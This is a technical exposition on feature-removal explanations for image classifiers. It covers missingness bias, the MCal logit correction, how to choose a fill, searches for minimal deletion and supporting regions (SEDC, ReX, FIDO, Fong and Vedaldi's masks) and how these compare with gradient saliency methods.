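Jain and colleagues coined the term "missingness bias". They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, removing more and more 16-by-16-pixel patches. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and deleted the corresponding tokens for ViT-S.

When half the patches were blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", perhaps because scattered black squares look like a crossword. It labelled one photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black, while ViT-S labelled it "flatworm" or "sea slug". Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were mostly unrelated in meaning to its original ones. Its predictions also changed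 quickly when the least conspicuous patches were removed first, so lost evidence is unlikely to be the main reason for the changes. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that blacking out random patches reduced accuracy faster than blacking out the most important patches first. The important patches lie together, so blacking them out doesn't create a crossword-like pattern.

Jain and colleagues then tested how the fill colour affects explanations. They made LIME maps with eight fill colours, one for each combination of red, green and blue fully on or off, and measured how well the top-ranked patches agreed for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the agreement was hardly better than between random maps. The ViT-S maps agreed perfectly because deleting tokens involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they are faithful.

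As Petsiuk and colleagues had done with RISE, they also removed the highest-ranked parts of each image first. They counted how many predictions survived, so fewer is better. For each network they used four sets of explanations:

- LIME maps for that network
- LIME maps for a copy of it trained from a different random start
- LIME maps for the other type of network
- random rankings

For ResNet-50, all four rankings changed the predictions at about the same rate. For ViT-S, the network's own maps worked best, followed by its copy's maps, while the ResNet-50 maps and the random rankings had little effect.

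The experiment used black patches both to make the maps and to test them, so either step could have caused the ResNet-50 result. Even a perfect map might have looked no better than chance in such a test. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches black, the four sets of maps became distinguishable and its own maps ranked first. However, retraining produces a different network, whose explanations may not apply to the original.

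The comparison also mixes two differences, the type of network and the way of removing patches. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for ViT-S as well. It remained far steadier than ResNet-50, although deleting tokens worked better still, so much of the advantage comes from the transformer rather than from token deletion. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that ResNet-50 also handles grey patches much better if its training included images with grey boxes, though the network trained this way still used the outline of the sunglasses.

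Filling the removed part with the average colour, a random colour or random pixels gave results close to those for black. Blurring it reduced the bias but did not remove it.

### MCal, a correction applied to the outputs

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and token deletion works only for some networks. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) proposes MCal, a correction that needs much less computation and adjusts the network's logits without changing the network itself. The paper's main example of the problem is a transformer that detects brain tumours in scans. Blacking out irrelevant patches changed its prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

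They measure the bias with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of frequencies departs from another. Let p be the share of complete inputs that the classifier assigns to a class, and q the share after the program has removed features at random. Then

bias = sum over all classes of q · ln(q / p)

If the classifier labels 50% of the complete scans and 90% of the masked scans "healthy", the bias is 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.5), or about 0.37. The bias is zero if masking doesn't change the percentage labeled "healthy".

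The measure can miss errors and can also count reasonable answers as bias. If masking changed the classifier's answer to "healthy" for 50 tumour scans and to "tumour" for 50 healthy scans, the share of each answer would stay the same and the bias would be zero, despite 100 wrong answers. Some of the removed patches contain the tumour, which makes "healthy" a reasonable answer, but it still counts as bias.

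MCal takes the list of logits z that the network produces for a masked input and replaces it with

u = Wz + b

W is a square table with one row and one column per class, and b is a list with one number per class. With four classes of brain scan, W and b contain 20 numbers in total. Suppose a masked scan gets logits of 1 for "tumour" and 2 for "healthy". If the correction adds 1.5 to the tumour logit and changes nothing else, the tumour logit becomes 2.5 and the classifier's answer changes back to "tumour".

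To find W and b, one collects many pairs of complete and masked inputs. The target for each masked input is the class c that the original network gave the complete one. The loss to minimise, averaged over all pairs, is the usual cross-entropy:

loss = ln(sum over all classes k of exp(u_k)) − u_c

This problem is convex, so any minimum of the loss that the search reaches is as good as any other. The network is frozen, so each z is a fixed list of numbers and u is a linear function of W and b. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and it stays convex when its inputs are linear in W and b and when the linear term u_c is subtracted. An average of such functions is also convex. The solution isn't unique, because adding the same amount to every corrected logit changes no probability. The guarantee also covers only the loss, which Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge is a different quantity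 from their measure of bias.

They recommend a separate correction for each amount of masking, because the bias grows with the share of features removed. For images, they fitted 16 corrections, ranging from no patches removed to 15/16 of the patches removed, and each took seconds to fit.

The tests of MCal covered eight medical datasets: three of images (brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue), two of exam questions and three of tables of patient data. The fills were black patches for the images, a dummy word for the questions and the column average for the tables. MCal often reduced the measured bias more than retraining or changing the network's design did, though retraining did best on the brain scans, reducing the bias to 0.0007. On two of the tables, a model with built-in support for missing values was more biased when it used that support than when it used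 an ordinary fill.

The comparison with retraining slightly favors MCal, because MCal uses different corrections for different amounts of masking, while retraining produces a single model. When MCal used one correction for all amounts, it usually did worse than retraining.

### Whether the corrected classifier is still the one to explain

Sridhar and colleagues themselves write that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier. A user who wants to know why the original network predicted "tumour" may object that the explanation describes the altered network instead.

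Correcting the logits changes much less than retraining does. The network's weights and everything it computes up to the logits stay the same, and the correction can use only the information about the image that the logits reflect. Applying it only to masked inputs also leaves the decision being explained unchanged.

But the reply is incomplete. Sridhar and colleagues report that the correction improved accuracy at every level of masking, including none. If accuracy on complete inputs went up, the corrected classifier must classify some of them differently from the original. W can also mix classes. If it adds part of the logit for one kind of tumour to the logit for another, a patch that affected only the first logit now receives attribution for the second as well.

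A deeper problem is that MCal is trained to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour. A sensible classifier predicts "healthy" when no tumour is visible. This default is part of how the classifier works, but MCal corrects it as if it were a bias. The training target also weakens some of the evidence that MCal improves explanations. On the brain scans, the patches LIME ranked highest were better at preserving the prediction on their own after the correction, but the corrected classifier had been trained to preserve its predictions under masking.

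A map made with MCal therefore explains the network together with its correction. It is useful as a check on the uncorrected map. If the same patches rank highest in both, missingness bias of this kind probably didn't produce the ranking. If the rankings differ, the corrected map can't show which patches the original network used.

### How to choose and check a fill

The choice of fill affects which explanation method appears best, and no fill can be assumed to work well. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) judged fills by whether they remove information and whether the resulting images stay close to what the network normally handles. None of the fills they tested did both well, and in-painting didn't resolve the conflict. They then used the network itself to generate a fill, an image that sets all the features in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This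 fill was a better compromise, but a separate one has to be generated for each network.

A quick way to check whether a fill is neutral is to run the classifier on an image containing only the fill. A neutral fill would give all classes nearly equal logits, but Picard and colleagues found that most fills produced a confident prediction. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports the same check on three sound classifiers. One of them gave an empty recording an average score of 0.61 for "silence", and mostly classified the average spectrum of a clip as "mains hum" and noise as "white noise".

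Passing this check is not enough, because a fill may act differently when mixed with real content. García-Peguinho and colleagues treated the 527 logits as coordinates of a point and drew a line from the output for pure fill to the output for the complete clip. Between 41% and 77% of the movement under partial masking was at right angles to this line, whereas the outputs would have stayed on it if masking only weakened the original evidence. Not all of that movement is distortion, since hiding the speech in a clip of speech and rain should affect some classes more than others. But a map of a single class's score does not show the sideways movement.

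The choice of fill should depend on the question. If the question is whether the network would still output "dog" for an ordinary photograph without the owner, in-painted background is the natural fill, and one should generate several versions and check them for new arms or new dogs. If it is whether the network used the owner's pixels, token deletion is preferable in a transformer and layer masking in a convolutional network. When only the outputs are available, one has to use ordinary fills and compare several with different weaknesses. *ICE* (2026) does this for language models by both deleting words and replacing them with words from other texts, because the side effects of a single method can be mistaken for the effect of the explanation.

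Controls can also help show how much of a change in score comes from the fill itself. In the photograph of the dog, a grey fill over the owner lowered the score from 84% to 60%. If the same grey shape, moved to several places on the wall behind, lowered it to about 63%, nearly all of the drop would come from the shape. The class that gained is also informative. If it was "statue" or "crossword puzzle", the network was probably responding to the fill. If in-painted versions without the owner score between 80% and 95%, the experiments give no good reason to think that the classifier needed the owner to answer "dog".

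## Finding the smallest region that decides the prediction

In the made-up dog photograph where either the head or the body is enough for a high "dog" score, occlusion, LIME and RISE all fail to show that one part can replace the other. Another approach is to search for the smallest combination of parts that decides the prediction.

This search has two versions. The smallest deletion region is the smallest part of the input whose removal stops the classifier from making the prediction. The smallest supporting region is the smallest part that preserves the prediction when everything else is removed. Chang and colleagues use both terms and credit the two goals to Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal (2017). In the dog photograph, the smallest deletion region is the head and body together. The smallest supporting region is the head or the body, whichever has fewer pixels.

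Many methods find a minimal region, from which no part can be removed without losing the prediction, rather than the smallest one. If the head and the body in an image are each enough to support the prediction, the body may be a minimal region even if it has three times as many pixels as the head. To count a prediction as kept, some methods require only that the top label stays the same, while others require the score to stay close to the original.

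### Necessary and sufficient evidence

A function with two inputs shows why both regions are needed. Let f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where each input is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if it has been removed.

| x₁ | x₂ | f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (1, 1), removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so neither input is necessary. Removing both changes the output to 0, so the smallest deletion region contains both inputs. Either input is sufficient to keep the output at 1, so there are two smallest supporting regions, each containing one input.

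For min(x₁, x₂), by contrast, removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so each input is necessary but neither is sufficient. Someone who knew only the first function's deletion region might wrongly conclude that it needs both inputs, as min does. A small supporting region combined with a large deletion region suggests that the evidence occurs more than once.

Adding pixels from the original image to a supporting region can change an image classifier's prediction, so a deletion region can change the prediction even if it leaves a supporting region untouched. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph that ResNet-50 labels "ladybug". A small set of its pixels, with the rest masked, also gets "ladybug", but adding only 10 or 20 more pixels from the photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt.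 A supporting region therefore guarantees the prediction only when all the other pixels are masked, not when some of them are restored.

### Removing segments until the class changes

Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, adapted to images the method that Martens and Provost had applied to the words of web pages. Their program, SEDC (search for evidence counterfactual), looks for a deletion region made of segments:

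1. Divide the image into segments and run the classifier with each segment replaced on its own. If any replacement changes the top label, stop.
2. Otherwise, take the set whose replacement lowered the original class's score the most, and try adding each remaining segment to it.
3. If any enlarged set changes the label, stop. Otherwise, repeat step 2 with the best set not yet extended, which may be a smaller one from an earlier round.

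If several sets change the label in the same round, SEDC reports the one that lowers the score the most.

Vermeire and Martens give the example of a photograph of a chihuahua divided into 37 segments. Replacing two segments near the nose with the image's average colour changed the label to "French bulldog". Finding them took at least 73 runs (37 with one segment replaced and 36 with two), whereas testing every possible set would take about 137 billion. Vermeire and Martens conclude that this network distinguishes the two breeds by the nose. A flat patch over a pointed muzzle might also look like a bulldog's flat face, in which case the fill itself would have helped change the label. However, random pixels and blurring also gave explanations that included the nose, so the average colour is probably not the only reason the label changed.

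Because the search is greedy, it can include unnecessary segments. Vermeire and Martens checked this on 100 photographs of cats by testing every subset of each explanation. They found a smaller explanation in two cases and none in 96. The other two checks timed out, one of them on a 23-segment explanation with more than eight million subsets. The explanations are therefore usually minimal, but a smaller set could still exist elsewhere in the image.

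Greedy search works worst on functions like min(1, x₁ + x₂). Removing either input alone doesn't lower the score, so the first round doesn't show that the two matter together. If an irrelevant segment lowers the score slightly, the search extends that one first. In the dog photograph, covering either the head or the body lowers the score a little, which is enough to guide the search.

On the cat photographs, Vermeire and Martens also compared SEDC with LIME and with SHAP, which estimates each segment's average contribution over many combinations of visible segments. Removing as many top-ranked segments as SEDC had needed changed the label in 49% of cases for LIME and 62% for SHAP. SEDC changed it in 100% of cases because it keeps searching until the label changes, so its higher figure isn't evidence of greater faithfulness. The comparison does show that the segments LIME and SHAP rank highest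 often fail to form a deletion region. SEDC was faster, averaging 2.8 seconds per image against 26 for LIME and 35 for SHAP, though it took much longer on images with a lot of scattered evidence.

A variant called SEDC-T removes segments until the classifier chooses a specified class. Vermeire and Martens used it on 2,121 misclassified photographs, with the correct class as the target, and it reached that class within 15 seconds for 86% of them. In one photograph of a beacon misclassified as a missile, it removed segments showing clouds that looked like an exhaust plume, which is a plausible reason for the mistake. But SEDC-T tries many replacements and keeps those that favour the target, so it may also select segments where the fill looks like the target class. Missingness bias can therefore be large for the selected segments even when it is small for an average segment.

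### Searching by causal responsibility

The usual test for a cause is whether the result would have been different without it. It fails for min(1, x₁ + x₂), as it does for the two vandals and the window. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality allows one to change other things first and then apply the test. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, give a simplified definition for images. A pixel is a cause of the label if there is a set of other pixels, called a witness, that meets two conditions:

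- masking the witness, or any part of it, leaves the label unchanged
- masking the witness and the pixel together changes the label

A pixel's degree of responsibility is 1 / (k + 1), where k is the number of pixels in its smallest witness. In min(1, x₁ + x₂), each input is a cause with the other as its witness, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. In min(x₁, x₂), no witness is needed, so each has a responsibility of 1.

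Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, present a later program, ReX, and start from a fully masked image instead. An explanation is now a minimal supporting region, meaning a minimal set of pixels that brings back the original label when restored. In causal terms, masking those pixels is a cause of the label's absence. A pixel's responsibility is now 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. This reverses the results for the two functions, giving each input 1 in min(1, x₁ + x₂) and 1/2 in min(x₁, x₂). The older definition gives more responsibility to necessary pixels, while the newer one gives more to pixels that can restore the label with few others. The paper's algorithm still uses the older formula, so it doesn't quite match the new definition.

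Exact search is out of the question. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and the number of possible sets runs to more than 15,000 digits. Chockler and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a given set is a minimal explanation is co-NP-complete, which puts it among problems for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm. ReX therefore approximates:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles, and run the classifier on every combination of visible and masked rectangles.
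2. Calculate each rectangle's responsibility from the combinations that keep the label.
3. Cut the rectangles in the smallest such combination into four again and repeat. If the label needs two rectangles together, keep one fully visible while dividing the other.
4. Stop when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or all four pieces have equal responsibility.
5. Repeat from 20 random starting cuts, and average the results into a map.
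6. Starting from a fully masked image, restore pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

The restored pixels are the explanation. They are sufficient, because ReX has tested them on the classifier, but some may be unnecessary.

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other methods by applying the last step to each method's map. For ImageNet photographs, the average share of the image that had to be restored was as follows, with the best-performing rivals shown:

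| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |

ReX found these smaller regions without an unusual amount of computation, taking about 6 seconds per image, including the final step. The comparison favours ReX, however, because its map ranks pixels by almost exactly what the test measures. A second test used photographs with a black patch added where it didn't change the label. With ResNet-50, 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other methods. Chockler and colleagues also count overlap with outlines drawn by people as a sign of quality, but this overlap measures plausibility.

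A sufficient region can be very small because it only has to keep the label in first place, and with 1,000 classes a label can come first with a low probability. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which also uses ReX, notes that the classifier may have very little confidence in these regions. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.60, but the sufficient region alone got only 0.04. They therefore propose a "complete" explanation, which has to be both sufficient and necessary, and can also be required to reach a minimum confidence. For the washbasin, such a region scored 0.76, and masking it changed the label to "toilet seat". Matching the original confidence of 0.60 took 82% of the image. The pixels this added to the complete explanation lowered the score, although on their own they were also labelled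 "washbasin".

### Learning a mask by gradient descent

SEDC and ReX need only the classifier's outputs. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, also use its gradients. Their mask m gives every position a value from 0 to 1, where 1 keeps the image as it is, 0 blurs it fully and values in between blur it partly. In what they call the deletion game, the program looks for the mask that minimises

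λ₁ · sum of (1 − m) + f(masked image)

where f is the probability of the original class. The first term is a penalty on size, without which blurring the entire image would be the easiest solution. The preservation game looks for a supporting region by minimising λ₁ · sum of m − f(masked image). In either game, the program computes how a slight change in each mask value would affect the total, moves all the values a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this 300 times.

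With only these two terms, the program tended to find artefacts, which are patterns in the mask that confuse the network without removing the evidence. One mask for a photograph of a cup had swirls along the rim. Another added sharp shapes to the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised. The search resembles constructing an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to change the classifier's answer.

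Fong and Vedaldi therefore made three changes. They learn a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, which they enlarge and blur. They shift the image randomly by up to three pixels, so that a mask has to work without exact alignment. They also add a penalty on roughness:

λ₁ · sum of (1 − m) + λ₂ · sum of |difference between neighbouring values of m|³ + average of f over the random shifts

Their usual settings are λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.01. Suppose a mask sets 81 of the 784 values to 0 and the rest to 1. The size penalty is about 0.008 wherever the 81 values are. If they form a 9-by-9 block, they have 36 sharp edges and the roughness penalty is 0.36. If they are scattered so that none touch, they have 324 sharp edges and the roughness penalty is 3.24. Since f can fall by at most 1, the scattered mask's penalty always outweighs the fall in f. Spreading each edge over four equal steps cuts its penalty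 to a sixteenth, because the differences are cubed, so the finished masks tend to have soft edges.

These restrictions exclude many artefacts, but they also limit what the method can discover. If a network relied on fine texture scattered over the image, the roughness penalty would keep the mask from showing it. Covert and colleagues describe the restrictions as key to getting visually compelling explanations, which is a reason to test the masks by more than their appearance.

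Fong and Vedaldi tested their learned masks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They blurred the masks further, turned them into plain on-off regions and filled these with a constant colour, noise or blur. The score fell quickly with all three fills, although the program had learned the masks with blur alone, so the effect probably didn't depend on a delicate pattern in the mask. They also measured the smallest box around the highlighted area that, when blurred, lowered the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. At each level, their boxes were smaller on average than those of the other methods they compared.

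In a photograph that the network labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the score. Fong and Vedaldi looked through some of the ImageNet pictures for this class and saw more spoons than jars, so the spoon was probably a spurious cue. The manual edits and the training images are both consistent with the mask, so together they give stronger evidence than the mask alone.

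In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) point out that score, area and roughness have no common unit, so different settings of λ₁ and λ₂ give different masks with no clear way to compare them. They instead fix the area at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the image and find the smooth mask of that area that keeps the class's logit highest. The explanation is the smallest area at which the logit reaches its value for the full photograph. This result is easier to interpret, but gradient descent may not find the best mask for each area, so a smaller mask might also be enough.

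For a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image got a higher "porcupine" score than the whole image. Some of the rest may have lowered the score, or the search may have found a mask that produced an unusually high score for this network. The score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### FIDO

Chang and colleagues replaced both the blur and the partly transparent mask. Their method, FIDO (fill-in the dropout region), learns a probability θ for each pixel. To try out a set of probabilities, it draws a random mask z, which is 1 where it keeps a pixel and 0 where it replaces one. The classifier then gets

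z · original image + (1 − z) · fill

The in-painting network CA-GAN, also called DeepFill-v1 and used by Agarwal and Nguyen, generates the fill from the pixels that the mask keeps. In-painting needs each pixel to be either kept or removed, so it wouldn't work directly with a mask that keeps 40% of a pixel.

The score s is the log-odds of the original class. To find a deletion region, FIDO minimises the average, over random masks, of

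s + λ · number of pixels replaced

and to find a supporting region, the average of

−s + λ · number of pixels kept

The published formulas swap the two penalties relative to the paper's definition of z, but the descriptions in words are clear. All probabilities start at 0.5. In each of 300 rounds, the program draws a batch of masks, fills the holes, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. A yes-or-no choice for each pixel has no gradient, so the program calculates one from a smooth approximation of the random draw. It also learns a coarser grid of 56 by 56 probabilities, with a mild roughness penalty. The final probabilities are the map. One photograph takes about a minute on a graphics processor.

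In the first test, Chang and colleagues used 1,971 ImageNet photographs and measured what proportion of the highlighted pixels (those with θ above 0.5) lay outside a box that people had drawn around the object. They treated these pixels as artefacts, and CA-GAN produced the smallest proportion of the six fills they compared. But a classifier may use the background. In another of their examples, FIDO highlighted the net around a fish, which they take as a sign that the net mattered to the classifier. Under the first test, that highlight would count as an artefact if it fell outside the box.

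The second test used 1,533 photographs that ResNet had classified correctly. Chang and colleagues replaced pixels in order of their rank in each map, using CA-GAN to fill the holes. They counted how many pixels they had to replace to reach a given percentage of the drop in log-odds caused by replacing the whole image. Maps from FIDO with CA-GAN required the fewest. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that using CA-GAN both to make and to test these maps may have improved the result. However, FIDO also did better with two other fills based on the surrounding pixels than with average colour, blur or noise, so the advantage isn't entirely due to using the same fill for both steps.

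They also tested whether CA-GAN alone accounted for the improvement by adding it to Fong and Vedaldi's method. This required a cut-off to turn the partly transparent mask into a hole, and the results varied greatly with the cut-off. Random masks with blur or noise gave more compact maps than Fong and Vedaldi's method with the same fills, and random masks with CA-GAN gave the most compact ones, so both the random masks and CA-GAN seem to have helped.

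FIDO did poorly at locating whole objects. Over 50,000 photographs, boxes drawn around its highlighted pixels were wrong 57% of the time, compared with 47% for a box placed in the centre of every image. Chang and colleagues had not expected it to do well, because the few pixels a classifier needs may cover only a small part of an object.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) avoids a separate search for every image by training a mask generator together with the classifier. The classifier learns to classify both the full image and a version with noise outside the mask, so the region the mask keeps is meant to be sufficient by design. This method can't explain an existing classifier, because the training produces a new one. The mask generator also receives the entire image, so it could in principle convey the class through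 the shape of the mask as well as the pixels it keeps.

### Why deletion regions had more artefacts

Chang and colleagues found that FIDO's deletion objective produced maps with more stray highlights than its supporting objective, especially when the fill was the average colour. They suspect that deletion is the easier task. With 1,000 classes, the probability of "dog" falls if an edit raises the logit of any of the other 999. The search can therefore succeed without removing any evidence of a dog, for example by making a patch of grass look slightly more like a maze. Adversarial examples can work the same way. A supporting region has to raise the probability of one particular class, and few accidental patterns will do that.

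Chang and colleagues suggest a second possible reason: the in-painting network may be better at generating background than objects, and a search for a supporting region mostly requires it to generate background. No separate experiment tests either explanation, but the first fits the artefacts that Fong and Vedaldi found in their own deletion masks. Chang and colleagues used the supporting objective for the rest of their experiments.

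Searching for a supporting region reduces the artefacts, but it can't show whether the classifier needed the dog's owner, which is a question about deletion. Researchers can search for a deletion region with one fill and then test it with several others. If the score falls only with the original fill, the region is probably an artefact.

### When several regions are minimal

A photograph can have several minimal supporting regions, as min(1, x₁ + x₂) does. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) defines such a region as a minimal set of patches that keeps more than 90% of the full image's confidence. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) searched for these regions in 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, using beam search, which extends a fixed number of promising sets at each step rather than only the best one. About 80% of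 the photographs had such a region covering at most a fifth of the image. About 30% had more than one, even when two regions could share at most one patch. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies the same kind of search to superpixels and collects as many regions per image as it can find.

The number of minimal supporting regions depends heavily on how much they are allowed to overlap. If a classifier outputs "dog" exactly when at least 25 of the 49 patches are visible, every set of 25 patches is a minimal supporting region. There are about 63 trillion such sets, and many differ by a single patch. Limiting the overlap leaves only regions that differ substantially.

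Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) show in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* that a single minimal region may not reveal every cue a classifier uses. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the minimal regions they found included part of the racket and had a confidence of about 0.23. A third contained part of the player's shorts and had a confidence of 0.25. Someone shown only one of the first two would think the classifier had learned to recognise rackets, but the third suggests that it had also learned a spurious cue.

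Most search methods return only one region, and which one may depend on small differences in score or on the random start. FIDO's map can't represent alternatives because it assigns each pixel an independent probability. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), its best supporting map keeps one input with certainty and drops the other, and either input is an equally good choice. In one example, Chang and colleagues got similar maps from four random starts, which shows that the search was stable, but not that there was only one region to find. ReX's map can have several peaks. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues used the map for a photograph of a starfish to extract four separate regions, each sufficient on its own.

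Even a complete list of regions would not show which of them the classifier used. The shorts were enough when everything else was masked, but the original photograph also contained the racket. Masking only the shorts doesn't show whether the network used them, because the racket might keep the score high even if the network had used both.

The two-input function has the same problem. A program that returns 1 if x₁ is 1, and otherwise returns x₂, has the same outputs as min(1, x₁ + x₂) in all four rows of the table, so it has the same deletion and supporting regions. But at (1, 1) the program never reads x₂, while min(1, x₁ + x₂) adds both inputs. Removing inputs and recording outputs can't reveal this difference.

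## How removal results differ from gradient saliency maps

An occlusion map takes hundreds of runs of the classifier, and a search for a decisive region can take thousands. A gradient map takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network to get the slope of the class's score with respect to every number in the input. Because gradient maps are so much faster to compute, people often use them as a substitute for removal. The two methods agree for some classifiers, but for others, removing a region changes the score a great deal even though the gradient there is zero.

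### What the gradient methods measure

The plain gradient map is about tiny changes to the input, not about removing part of it.

Ancona and colleagues explain why this matters with a formula that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂

The slopes are 1.05 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final amount if it goes into x₂. But if the person has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, x₁ provides $105,000 of the final $115,000. The slopes show where the next dollar would add the most, but they are a poor guide to how much each investment contributed to the total.

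Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives the $105,000 and the $10,000. For a network, it estimates what each pixel would contribute if the slopes measured at this photograph stayed constant as the pixel values dropped to zero.

In most networks the slopes change along the way. Integrated gradients therefore averages them over a path. If r is the fill and x the photograph, the attribution of feature i is

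(xᵢ − rᵢ) · average slope in xᵢ along the straight line from r to x

With a black fill, the images along the line are copies of the photograph that brighten steadily from black to normal. The attributions that integrated gradients assigns to the pixels add up to f(x) − f(r), the difference between the network's output for the photograph and its output for the fill. This property is called completeness.

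Multiplying by the pixel's distance from a black fill favours white pixels and neglects black ones, even when the black pixels make up the object, as Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*. Integrated gradients then gives a completely black pixel a score of zero, however the network uses it, so a map of a black cat may highlight the background but not the cat.

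### Grad-CAM and its "counterfactual" map

Grad-CAM measures slopes at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. This layer produces a stack of grids, each of which records how strongly one learned filter responded at each position. In the VGG network the grids have 14 by 14 positions. Selvaraju and colleagues calculate the map in three steps:

1. For each grid Aₖ, average the slope of the class's logit over all positions. This gives one weight, αₖ.
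2. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together.
3. Set all negative values to zero, and enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

The map is max(0, sum over k of αₖ · Aₖ). It shows roughly where the network detected patterns that would raise the logit if they were slightly stronger.

Selvaraju and colleagues also propose what they call a counterfactual explanation, made by reversing the sign of the gradients. They say that removing what appears in the highlighted regions would make the network more confident in the class. Reversing the gradients changes the sign of every weight, and so of the sum at every position. The new map therefore shows exactly the values that step 3 had set to zero. The map doesn't specify an altered photograph, and the claim about removal is a prediction from the gradients. They illustrate the method with one photograph of a cat and a dog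 and report no test in which they covered the regions, though anyone with the network could run one in a few seconds.

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" compares ordinary Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The average rank correlation was 0.254, against 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network. The paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. But a correlation of 0.254 is still low, and anyone using Grad-CAM to predict which patches mattered under occlusion would often be wrong.

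### When occlusion equals gradient times input

For a linear model, removing an input by setting it to zero gives the same result as gradient times input. If f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, setting xᵢ to zero removes only the term wᵢxᵢ, so the score drops by wᵢxᵢ. The gradient with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ, so gradient times input is also wᵢxᵢ. If xᵢ is instead replaced with a nonzero value rᵢ, the score drops by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), and the two methods still agree if the gradient is multiplied by xᵢ − rᵢ rather than xᵢ.

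For a nonlinear model, imagine turning feature i down gradually from xᵢ to zero while the others stay as they are. The total change in the score is the sum of the small changes along the way, and each small change is the slope at that point times the size of the step. So, as Ancona and colleagues show,

drop from removing feature i = xᵢ · average slope in xᵢ while xᵢ goes from 0 to its full value

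Gradient times input uses the slope at the end of this route, where the photograph is intact, while occlusion uses the average slope over the whole route. Integrated gradients also uses an average slope, but along a different route, on which all the features fade at the same time.

Ancona and colleagues prove that these methods agree for every set of removed features only when the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. They found such a case in a very shallow network that classified film reviews, where each word contributed to the output almost independently. Gradient times input also came close to occlusion for some small networks that classified handwritten digits. With Inception V3, a large network for classifying photographs, the gradient methods were poor even at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the score.

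### Saturation in a function with two inputs

Gradient methods and removal also give different results for the function min(1, x₁ + x₂), used earlier as an example of evidence that occurs twice. Suppose the inputs can now take any value, with x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and that removing an input replaces it with zero. The sum is 1.7, so the output is 1.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
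| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 |

Both gradients are zero because the sum is well above 1, so raising or lowering either input slightly leaves the output at 1. Researchers call this saturation. Multiplying each gradient by its input still gives zero.

Removing x₁ leaves only 0.2, so the output falls by 0.8. The rule about average slopes gives the same figure. With x₂ fixed at 0.2, the slope in x₁ is 1 until x₁ reaches 0.8 and is 0 from there to 1.5. The average slope is 0.8 / 1.5, and multiplying it by the change in x₁, which is 1.5, gives 0.8. Removing x₂ leaves 1.5, which is enough on its own to keep the output the same.

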